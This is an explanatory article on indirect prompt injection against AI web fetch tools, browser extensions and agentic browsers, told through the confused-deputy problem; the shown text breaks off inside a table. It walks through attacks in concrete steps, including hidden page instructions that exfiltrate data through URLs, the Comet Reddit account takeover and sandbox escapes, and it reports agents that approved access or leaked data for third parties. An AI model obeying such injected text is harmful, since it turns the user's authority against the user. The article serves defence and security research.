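# Prompt injection through web fetch tools and browser extensions: how AI assistants are made to misuse their users' authority

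## What is a confused deputy, and why can an AI assistant become one?

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that ends up using its authority for a party who lacks that authority. The term dates from 1988 and was first applied to a compiler. Security researchers now also apply it to AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models. These assistants answer questions, fetch web pages and, in some products, click and type in a browser where the user is logged in. An assistant acts with its user's access, but text on a web page or other software in the same browser can sometimes make it use that access for someone else.

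Suppose a user has a long product review open and asks the assistant to summarize it. The page's author has included a few sentences, perhaps hidden from human readers, that tell the assistant to find something in the user's mailbox and pass it on. The assistant has to read the page to summarize it, so it reads these instructions too. It may well ignore them. If it follows them, it opens the mailbox with access the user granted for the user's own tasks, so nobody has to break in or steal a password.

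### Hardy's compiler

The failure is older than language models, and the early case is easier to understand because its program was simple. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about events around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

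The engineers also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record these in a file called STAT, which was also in SYSX. The compiler needed its own permission to write there, so they gave it what the operating system called a home files license, which let a program write to files in its home directory.

SYSX also held BILL, the file containing the company's billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost the data.

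Hardy then has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It could not reject file names in other directories, since customers had good reasons to send output there, or in SYSX, since some people had legitimate access to it. A special rule for BILL would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The operating system applied its rule properly. The license, added for an unrelated purpose, made the old code wrong. To foresee the trouble, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

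The compiler had both the permissions of the customer who ran it and additional authority from its license. Its programmers meant it to use the license for STAT and the customer's permissions for the debugging file, but the request to the operating system contained only a file name. The compiler was a deputy with authority its caller lacked, and the operating system had no record, when it checked the request, of whose authority the deputy was using.

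Later writers often simplify the story. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the compiler permission over BILL itself, and notes that this simplification doesn't change the point. It does omit that the original license covered a whole directory when the job required one file. A narrower license would have saved the billing records but not removed the confusion, since a customer could still have named STAT and had the compiler overwrite the statistics. Hardy warns readers who try their own repair that STAT needs protecting too.

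### Ambient authority and capabilities

Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by declaring which of its two authorities it was using. A request for BILL under the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and permissions also governed things other than files. The rules for opening a file had grown too, and contained fourteen logical operators the last time Hardy wrote them down.

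The problem was what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone entitled to pass. Nobody has to say why they want to go through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file without presenting credentials, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

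The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to pass, and knowing the file's name would not be enough. Miller and colleagues argue that this common form of the attack cannot occur when every reference to a resource also carries permission to use it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* recommends the same remedy for AI agents. It says a grant should specify which action the agent may take on which resource, rather than leaving this to be inferred from the agent's identity or role.

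A program that uses capabilities can still be confused. If it holds a separate capability for each purpose but tries them all until one works, it is as exposed as before. Miller and colleagues therefore also require the program to keep each authority tied to the purpose for which it received it. A compiler's programmer can arrange that, but it is much less clear how anyone would do so with a language model.

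### The web's older version of the problem

Browsers constantly rely on ambient authority. When a user logs in to a site, the server opens a login session and gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with later requests. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the standard for cookies, explains that servers commonly put only a random identifier in the cookie and use it to look up the user's session. After the user types a password once, the server treats every request that carries the cookie as coming from that user.

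To keep sites apart, browsers compare origins. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, so an encrypted and an unencrypted version of the same site count as two. WHATWG, in *Loading web pages*, a chapter of the HTML standard, treats pages that share an origin as trusting each other and having the same authority, and pages from different origins as potentially hostile. The rule that stops a page from one origin reading data that belongs to another is the same-origin policy. A university course text, CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, has the plain example: a user has Gmail open in one tab and a malicious site in another, and the policy keeps the malicious site away from the mail. (An assistant that reads one tab and types into the next can carry information across this boundary, whatever the policy forbids the pages themselves.)

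Broadly, the policy lets one origin send information to another but not receive information from it, according to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*. A ban on sending would also have banned links between sites, which the web depends on. Attackers exploit this permission to send in cross-site request forgery (CSRF).

MDN's guide for web developers, *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, illustrates the attack with a bank. A user who has signed in to the bank visits another site, where a page makes the browser submit a transfer request to the bank. The browser may attach the bank's cookie, as it would for any request to the bank. The bank's server finds a valid cookie and moves the money. The attack works without the attacker ever learning what the cookie contains.

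This is the same problem as in the compiler example, with a web address in place of the file name. Barth traces the flaw to cookies being ambient authority: the address in the request specifies what should happen, the cookie authorises it, and the two can come from different parties. Bingler (2026) keeps this passage in *Cookies*, the November 2026 draft of the standard's successor.

Web developers contained the problem without giving up cookies. Their classic method is a token, an unpredictable value that the server places in its own pages and requires with each form submission. The same-origin policy stops an attacker's page from reading the bank's page, so it cannot supply the value. Modern web frameworks usually have this built in, although MDN cautions that developers must still find every place in their site that needs it. In a newer method that takes less work, the browser labels each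 request with where it came from (the same origin, a different one, or the user directly), and the server rejects any request from a different origin that would change something. In *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Valsorda (2025) calls CSRF a confused deputy attack, reports that all major browsers have sent this label since 2023, and recommends checking it as the main defence.

A site can also mark its cookies so that the browser withholds them from many requests that begin on other sites. Browser makers tried to make a form of this the default, but Valsorda says the rollout "mostly failed" because it broke too many existing sites, single sign-on in particular. Bingler still values the marking as one layer of defence and urges developers to keep the usual server-side checks.

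The token and the browser's label both give the server evidence that Tymshare's operating system lacked of who initiated the request. The attacker's page cannot forge this evidence, and the server can check it with a few lines of ordinary code that return the same answer every time.

### Prompt injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, followed an instruction inside a text instead of translating the text as asked. Warning the model beforehand that the text might contain tricks did not help. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" and pointed to the way developers were building products on the model, by adding the user's text to the end of a fixed instruction and sending the result as one string.

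Within days the public had a live target. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work, and people had it repeating its own instructions and threatening the president. This is direct prompt injection: the person typing to the system overrides what its developer told it to do. It can embarrass a company. The attacker and the user are the same person, though, so there is seldom anyone else's authority to steal. (Jailbreaking is a near relation, in which a user talks a model out of its restrictions.)

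In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed how an attack works when the attacker and the user are different people. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant but writes instructions into content it will later read, such as a web page or an email. The assistant then follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake and colleagues tested several systems, including the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read and summarise the page a user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. This was the product-review case from the beginning of this section, in a product that was already public in early 2023. Greshake and colleagues likened reading untrusted text to running untrusted code, and expected the danger to grow as assistants gained the power to call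 other software.

Willison's name for the flaw alludes to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A careless website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor has typed, so a visitor who types part of a command can get it run. The fix, which is about as complete as any in security, is to send the command and the visitor's input separately, in a parameterised query, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix in language models, with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had both slots and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Willison had already admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published four days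 after naming the flaw, to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

An AI assistant can become a confused deputy because its language model receives instructions and web content together. Before each reply, the product assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and the text of any page the assistant has fetched. The model receives this prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, identifies this as the central difference between the two attacks. A database engine has separate mechanisms for carrying out commands and storing values, whereas a language model only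 predicts the next token, so it processes an instruction from a stranger's web page in the same way as one from the user.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by marking which parts of a prompt are data, training models to prioritize the real instructions, and running detectors over incoming text. David C describes all three as overlaying a distinction on a technology that does not make it. The marks are more text for the model to interpret, and they only make one reading of the prompt more likely than another. By contrast, a server that checks the browser's label on a request either accepts or refuses the request, and nothing the attacker writes in it can change the result.

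### Three kinds of product

How much an injected instruction can accomplish depends on what the assistant is able to reach, and products differ widely in this.

The web fetch tool, which has the least access, retrieves a page and gives its text to the model. It usually runs on the vendor's servers without the user's cookies, so a bank or mail service would treat it as a visitor who isn't logged in. But the model reading the page also has access to the user's conversation and often to other tools. *Security Like It's 1977*, by the security company Semgrep, describes how an assistant connected to several outside services, such as a file system, a database and company accounts, accumulates ambient authority from all of them. The assistant has no mechanism for noting that a request came from an email and should therefore have access only to email tools.

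An assistant extension, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, is an add-on to an ordinary browser. It can read pages, click, type and navigate, which makes it a browser agent, and it does so in the user's own browser with the user's sessions open. When it presses a button on the bank's site, the bank receives the user's cookie. The checks that contained CSRF help little here, because the click takes place on the bank's own page and the resulting request looks like the user's. Other add-ons run in the same browser, and a malicious or compromised one may be able to send messages to the assistant without going through a web page.

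In an agentic browser, such as ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, the vendor builds the agent into the browser itself. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI said too little about prompt injection at the launch. OpenAI's security chief then posted about it at length. The agent can use the same logged-in sessions as an extension could, but one company now writes both the assistant and the program that is supposed to isolate websites from each other.

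### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Much of Hardy's diagnosis applies directly to AI assistants. The assistant holds authority that a web page's author lacks, the author gets the assistant to use it, and the mail service or bank receives only a properly authorised request. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026. Chu traced every surveyed attack on the layer where agents use tools to one cause, called "principal trust inversion" in the survey (a principal is the party on whose behalf a program acts). Chu sorted the papers alone, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but the pattern fits Hardy's account.

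The comparison is inexact because a web page's author does not call the assistant the way Tymshare's customer called the compiler. The customer ran the compiler and entered a file name where one was expected. A page's author does neither, and the page becomes a source of requests only because the model interprets some of its sentences as requests. Tymshare's customer could choose where the debugging output went, but could not make the compiler do anything except compile and write its files. A page's author can propose both the action and its target in ordinary language, and the model may work out the steps.

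This makes the old remedy, capabilities, harder to apply. Each file the compiler wrote had a definite purpose, because a programmer had written one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging. Capabilities supplied the missing way to express that purpose to the operating system. In an assistant, the purpose is not fixed in advance. The model forms it from the text in its context, some of which the attacker wrote. Even with a separate, well-labelled capability for every resource, the model still has to decide which one the task calls for, and the attacker's text can influence that decision. David C goes as far as to call language models "inherently confusable". At the least, the association between an authority and its purpose, which Miller and colleagues ask the program to maintain, has to be kept outside the model to be reliable.

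Some harm from prompt injection doesn't fit the confused deputy model. Greshake and colleagues point out that injected text can make an assistant give a false summary or leave out a source that the attacker wants to hide. This misinforms a user who trusted the assistant, but no access rule would have caught it because the assistant didn't misuse any permission.

An AI assistant also differs from Tymshare's compiler in a way that helps the defender. The compiler would have overwritten BILL every time a customer asked, because it could not detect that the request was suspicious. A model that interprets what it reads can sometimes recognise that instructions about a mailbox don't belong in a product review, and continue with the summary. Because it will not do so every time, a single demonstration is not enough, as it was for the compiler. Researchers have to run many attempts and report an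 attack success rate, the share of injection attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal.

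## How can a page retrieved by a web fetch tool steer an assistant and carry data out?

A web fetch tool only reads pages, and it does so without the user's cookies. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly got assistants that could browse the web to pass private information to an outsider. They did this by writing some of the text that the assistants read in normal use, and did not have to break into the vendor's servers or the user's computer.

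### One fetch, step by step

Suppose a user pastes in the address of an article and asks for a summary. In Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for developers who build products on the company's Claude models, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The model decides that it needs the page and names the address in a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out.
2. A server requests the page from the website.
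3. Software turns the response into text. It handles PDF files as well as web pages, but it doesn't run the scripts that some sites use to build their pages.
4. The software adds the text to the conversation.
5. The model processes the conversation, now including the page, and either answers the user or makes another tool call.

Ordinary code retrieves the page and converts it to text, and instructions in the page have no effect on that code. They can influence the model once the text enters the conversation, because the model then computes its answer and any further tool calls from tokens that include the page's text. That text can easily be longer than the user's request. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF, while a request for a summary might take twenty.

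Newer versions of the tool let the model write a short program that discards irrelevant parts of a page before the rest reaches the conversation. This may remove a hidden instruction by chance, but Anthropic offers it to save tokens and maintain the quality of answers, and it is not a reliable defence.

The model can also fetch more pages after the first. Anthropic sets no default limit on fetches, although a developer can, so a request for one summary may lead the model through a series of pages, each influencing which one it fetches next. According to Chu, a document that an agent retrieves during a routine search can also corrupt the agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing visibly wrong at either point.

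### Why a fetch without cookies can still leak data

A fetch tool has no cookies, so it can't access the user's accounts on other sites. But private data is often already in the conversation, such as a contract the user uploaded, or available through a single tool call, such as email in a connected mailbox.

Many assistants also keep information about their users between conversations. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, reports that software in Claude's everyday chat product condensed the user's recent conversations into a few paragraphs once a day and inserted these into every new conversation. A separate tool let Claude search the full history. Paul argues that the resulting profile would be good enough for blackmail, impersonation or getting past security questions.

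A web fetch tool can carry data out because the address it requests can contain that data, and the server that receives the request can record it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of ChatGPT providing a link to a car search service. Opening the link helps the user find a car, but also tells the service that the user lives in London. The user would probably be happy to share that. An attacker, however, can inject an instruction for the model to request an address on the attacker's own server that contains something the user would never have shared.

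The attacker doesn't need a reply, and the user may see nothing. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, and that a request can happen in the background when an application loads an image or previews a link. The model's visible answer can still be an accurate summary of the article. The vendor's privacy promises don't help much here. Anthropic has an arrangement under which it retains none of a customer's data, but an earlier version of its *Web fetch tool* warns that website publishers may keep any data sent to them in an address.

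The same-origin policy limits what a web page can read from other sites, so the requests it sends to them contain little of value. An assistant with a fetch tool can both read the user's private data and send requests.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposes checking a set of tools for three things that together expose the user to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An attacker who controls some of the content can try to make an assistant with all three collect the data and send it, but this theft fails if any one is missing.

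An assistant whose only tool is web fetch poses no risk of data theft if it has no memory of the user, no files and no connected accounts, and the conversation concerns only public matters. It may well read a hostile page, and it can send requests to the attacker's server, but it has nothing private to put in them. The page could still make it give a false summary.

If the user also connects a mailbox, even with read-only permission, the two tools together complete the trifecta, although neither looks dangerous by itself. The mailbox supplies two of the three parts, because it holds private data and anyone who knows the user's address can put text in it. The fetch tool supplies the third, a way to send data out. An attacker could email the instructions instead of putting them on a web page, and use the fetch tool only to carry the data away. Someone who reviewed the tools one at a time would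 approve both, and in many products it is the user who combines them, by switching on a connection in a settings menu.

Willison says an attacker can "easily trick" an assistant with all three capabilities, but Paul's experience in 2026 suggests that it takes more work. Simple injections worked unreliably against Claude, and Paul tried several cover stories before finding one that Claude accepted. So the trifecta is a better guide to what a successful injection could do than to how often injections succeed. Willison still relies on it because a model doesn't behave the same way every time and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so a developer cannot be confident that a warning in the prompt will always work.

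The test also covers only data theft. An assistant that can run programs on the user's machine can do damage there without sending any data out. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, asked Anthropic's programming assistant to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed.

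### Addresses inside the network

A fetch tool can also be a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler was, with little involvement from a language model. Suppose a company runs its own fetch tool on a server inside its network. Other services on that network, such as a staff directory or an administration page, may answer any machine that can reach them, on the assumption that only the company's machines can. An outsider who cannot connect to these services can still supply one of their addresses. If the fetch tool requests that address, the service answers because the request came from one of the company's machines.

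Web security specialists call this server-side request forgery. It is older than AI assistants, and even a simple program that makes link previews can have the flaw. The outsider names the target, as Tymshare's customer did, and the server supplies the authority, which comes from its position on the network. The internal service checks where the request came from but cannot determine who prompted it.

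A fixed rule deals with this flaw well because the flaw doesn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. The tool can refuse every private address, including any it reaches through a redirect from a public page. According to the August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic blocks private addresses, along with pages whose owners have asked automated visitors to stay away. Developers who write their own fetch tools have to block private addresses themselves.

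### Anthropic's rule: only addresses already in the conversation

An attacker's public website is harder to exclude, since it looks like any other. Anthropic's main defence is to prevent the tool from fetching an address that the model has composed. The address must already have appeared in the conversation, in a message from the user, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or the results of an earlier search or fetch.

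This rule blocks the most common form of the attack, in which injected text tells the model to add private data to the attacker's URL and visit the result. The tool refuses the new URL because it has never appeared before. Ordinary code makes this comparison, so the tool refuses the URL even if the page has fully persuaded the model. Willison (2025) judged this ban on URLs composed by the model to be the most protective of Anthropic's restrictions.

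The list of permitted sources is the weak point because outsiders write some of them. Willison noticed part of this problem in September 2025. A developer's application may paste outside content into a user's message, and results from the developer's tools also count as permitted sources. A fetched page is a clearer example because its author chooses its links.

On 9 July 2026, Paul disclosed a working attack on that last permission. Claude's chat product let the fetch tool follow links on pages it had already fetched, so that Claude could browse a site as a person would. Paul controlled the site and its links, so he could get information from which links Claude followed. In his test, Claude leaked the user's name, employer and home town, and nothing in the conversation showed that it had. Every request complied with the rule, because Anthropic had trusted links on fetched pages even though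 an attacker could have chosen all of them.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in the chat product by removing the fetch tool's ability to follow links inside pages it has fetched, according to Willison (2026). It paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. Claude can no longer use this tool to open a link from a fetched page unless a search or the user supplies the linked address. For developers, however, Anthropic still listed earlier fetch results among the permitted sources of addresses in August 2026, with a warning that some risk of exfiltration remains.

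Anthropic tells developers to use the web fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Either choice removes one part of the trifecta. For developers worried about exfiltration, it suggests turning the tool off, limiting the number of fetches, or restricting the tool to known safe domains. Limiting fetches reduces how much can leak, but even a few could still leak a name and an employer.

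### Lists of approved domains

Willison called a list of allowed domains a much stronger mechanism than the rule about addresses. If the tool can contact only a company's own documentation site, it can't send a request to an attacker's server, whatever the model outputs.

A list of approved domains can let in sites the developer didn't intend. Anthropic notes that an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, and that characters from different alphabets can look identical, so a name on the list may not be the one the developer thinks it is. OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on lists of trusted sites in a general assistant. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can begin at an approved domain and end at the attacker's. People also visit far more of the web than any list covers, so a strict list would produce constant false alarms, which teach users to click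 through warnings.

Even a correct list of permitted domains may limit which companies receive data without limiting which of their customers can open it. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with a user's files, allows outgoing traffic by default only to certain domains. Willison (2026) relayed a finding from the security firm PromptArmor in January 2026 that files could still leave, because a permitted domain accepted uploads to other people's accounts as well as the user's.

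A list of approved domains does not make the pages on them trustworthy. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) observe in *IPI-proxy* that an attacker could place an injection in any wiki page, comment field or third-party widget on an approved domain that they can write to. The list therefore mainly limits where data can be sent. It reduces exposure to untrusted content only as far as the listed sites control what strangers post.

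### OpenAI's check for public addresses

In September 2025, the security firm Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a data exfiltration flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads many sources to compile a report. OpenAI introduced mitigations that blocked the attack. The press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* says Radware then got around them "with modest effort", using a close variant that it named ZombieAgent. The data went out directly from ChatGPT's servers, so a company watching its employees' computers would have seen no sign of a breach. ZombieAgent also planted entries in the assistant's long-term memory, which allowed it to persist beyond the conversation in which it began.

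In January 2026 OpenAI described a check that depends less on recognizing attacks. OpenAI keeps an index of addresses that its crawler, a program that explores the web automatically, has found on public pages. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has found is much less likely to contain a user's secrets. Before an agent automatically loads an address, software looks for that exact address in the index and lets the agent load it if it is there. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

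This check is stricter than Anthropic's rule. An attacker's page can introduce a new address into the conversation by linking to it, but it cannot add that address to the crawler's existing records. Some harmless links will also fail the check. For example, some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and OpenAI then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a defence called Safe Url for cases where an injection has already convinced the agent. If a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user that information and requires confirmation, or blocks the request. Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research and navigation in the Atlas browser.

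OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak user data through the URL when it fetches something. The agent still reads hostile pages, and their text can mislead it or the user. A user who sees the warning can open the link anyway.

Data may also leave without a web fetch. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* reported a hidden path to the public internet from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files without the user's knowledge or approval. OpenAI had treated that environment as sealed, and a check on web addresses cannot stop data sent over a connection that bypasses the check.

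### Lockdown Mode

For people with more to lose from a leak, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, which blocks most of the ways data can get out at once. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only cached content, which is copies of pages OpenAI already holds. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so no data reaches the server logs of whoever wrote the page.

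OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, as it stood in December 2026, lists the mode's other restrictions. Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable. ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and the user cannot approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor. Search results may be stale or missing. OpenAI says the mode is not for everyone.

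Lockdown Mode restricts the external communication part of the trifecta and leaves the other two, access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, mostly in place. Memory and file uploads work as before. A cached page or an uploaded document can still contain an injection that produces a wrong answer. Willison (2026) thought the design looked "really good". It is meant to stop data from being sent out even when a malicious instruction works, rather than to recognise every such instruction.

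Lockdown Mode deliberately leaves some ways for data to get out. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and a user can turn it off for a single chat. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which to allow. OpenAI advises them to ask who can see the result of an action. A comment on a shared document, for instance, can carry data to an attacker who has access to the document. OpenAI therefore recommends against letting even a trusted app write anything unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see it.

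Data could also leave through a flaw in the ChatGPT feature that previews web pages ChatGPT has coded. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported on 5 November that Check Point had found the flaw and OpenAI had fixed it on 18 September. OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox, a restricted area that was supposed to keep them from contacting outside servers without the user's consent. OpenAI's software intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's underlying permissions still allowed pop-ups, which could escape the restrictions. An attacker could then extract chat data by delivering a crafted prompt, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat to a user, and in the desktop application this required no click.

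The data left through a display feature, which OpenAI had trusted to stay inside its sandbox, while the limit on browsing held. A week earlier, Parameter Labs had disclosed a different flaw in the same component that could let an attacker take over the account of a user who opened a shared chat. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concluded that AI security controls are no stronger than the application around them.

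## What changes when the assistant works inside a logged-in browser?

Unlike a web fetch tool, a browser agent can open private data on every site where the user is logged in, so an attacker does not need the user to have connected a mailbox or uploaded a file. The agent can also act on those sites as the user.

### Why the same-origin policy doesn't stop the agent

The same-origin policy governs the scripts that web pages run. The browser gives each script the origin of its page and stops it from reading data from pages with a different origin. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy has never covered a person who copies an account number from one tab and pastes it into another. No script has read anything across origins, and the person evidently meant to move the number.

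A browser agent moves data between tabs much as a person does. It reads the page in one tab, keeps the text in its conversation, and later types some of it into a page in another tab. Neither page's scripts have accessed the other page, so the browser doesn't block the transfer. The same-origin policy still prevents a malicious page from reading the user's mail directly. But text on that page can lead the agent to read the mail and write it somewhere the page's author can see.

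The defences against cross-site request forgery (CSRF) don't help either, because the agent submits the site's own form. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, finds clickjacking a closer match. In this older attack, a malicious page contains a genuine page in disguise, so that the user presses a button without knowing what it does. Sites prevent clickjacking by forbidding other pages to display them, but this doesn't protect an agent, which opens the site directly.

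Hossen built test sites to see how readily an agent would move from one to another. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page pointed to an access request on a different site, and the agent went there and approved it, giving a third party access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asked for setup work without giving details, and the page supplied the address that would receive the account's future billing events. In all 73 runs without a defence, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed these actions. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, no agent attempted either action in 92 runs.

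The perfect score is for tests with one direct, visible note per scenario, on a server that didn't ask for a password or further confirmation. On another version of the pages, an older OpenAI model approved the access in 4 of 10 runs, and a less direct note in small print worked on Haiku in 4 of 10.

Hossen also tested a task in which the user named one account and the page asked for access to another. Haiku submitted an approval for the page's account in all five runs. Like Hardy's compiler, it used authority given by one party to carry out another's request. GPT-5.5 reported the mismatch and approved nothing in eight runs.

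### "Email a summary of this article"

A browser maker can't forbid agents to carry text between sites without breaking ordinary tasks. If a user asks an agent to email a colleague a summary of an article, the agent reads the article on a news site, opens the user's webmail, writes a message and sends it. The agent has moved text from one origin into a page from another, and has used the user's mail session to send it to a third person.

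Suppose the article contains an injection that makes the agent send the attacker something from the mailbox. The agent still reads the same article, opens the same mailbox and fills in the same form as it would to send the summary. A ban on moving between the two sites would prevent both the theft and the summary. A one-way rule that let text pass from the article to the mailbox but not back would stop an attacker from collecting the stolen mail in the article's comments, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending the mail straight from the mailbox. The harmless task and the theft differ in what the message contains and who receives it, and the browser can't distinguish them without information about what the user wanted.

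Google describes a similar case in explaining the security design of Chrome's agent, where an agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on another site. Google accepts that agents inherently need to work across sites, but says that an attacker who takes control of an unrestricted agent has in effect bypassed Site Isolation, the part of Chrome's design that keeps websites apart.

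### Brave's test of Comet

An early public demonstration came from Brave, a browser company that was developing its own agent and examined Perplexity's agentic browser, Comet, for comparison. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) describes an attack that began when a user opened a Reddit post in Comet and pressed the button for a summary. With no further action from the user, Comet's agent followed instructions hidden in one of the comments. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, had Perplexity email a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could use these to take over the Perplexity account.

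Anyone can comment on Reddit, so the attacker didn't need to own a website. The same-origin policy wasn't technically broken, because Reddit's page never read Gmail. Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request, then let the model act in any logged-in account. Chaikin and Sahib recommend separating the two kinds of text, but say the browser must still treat the model's output as potentially unsafe. They want the browser to check each action against the user's request and to involve the user in sensitive ones. They also question whether an agent summarising Reddit discussions needs access to email at all.

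Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made an initial fix, which Brave found incomplete on 28 July. Brave's final test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then tested again, concluded that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reported it a second time.

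Perplexity disagreed. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." Both companies may have been right, since a patch can stop the attack that Brave demonstrated without stopping similar ones. Two months later, Brave found that instructions could also reach Comet's agent through screenshots.

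Perplexity had seen a similar result before it launched Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an April 2025 audit that Perplexity hired the security firm to perform. The auditors used four injection techniques, and each exploit sent the user's Gmail messages to an outside server after the user asked for a summary of a web page. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. In Brave's report, three months after the audit, a request for a summary again exposed the contents of a Gmail account.

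Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed prompt injection was not a problem only in Comet, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas.

### Trail of Bits' trust zones

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, January 2026) gives a more general account, based on attacks against several agentic browsers. Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and vendors agree on how and when to publish.

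Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser into four trust zones. Data should move between them only in controlled ways. The chat context is the agent's conversation and working state. Third-party servers run the language model, and data that reaches them has left the user's control. Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages.

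Every tool an agent has moves data between these zones, and Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes. It also compares its attacks to older web flaws, including CSRF and cross-site scripting (XSS). In XSS, an attacker gets a website to include a script in its own page, so the browser runs the script with that website's origin. In reflected XSS, the script typically arrives in a link that the victim opens. In persistent XSS, the website stores the script, perhaps in a comment, and delivers it to everyone who views the page.

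| Class of violation | What happens | An attack that used it | Older flaw it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted content enters the chat context | A document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon | Reflected XSS |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent used the user's cookies to read personal data on another site, then leaked it | CSRF |
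| Reverse context in | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent silently logged the user in to an attacker's account | None named |
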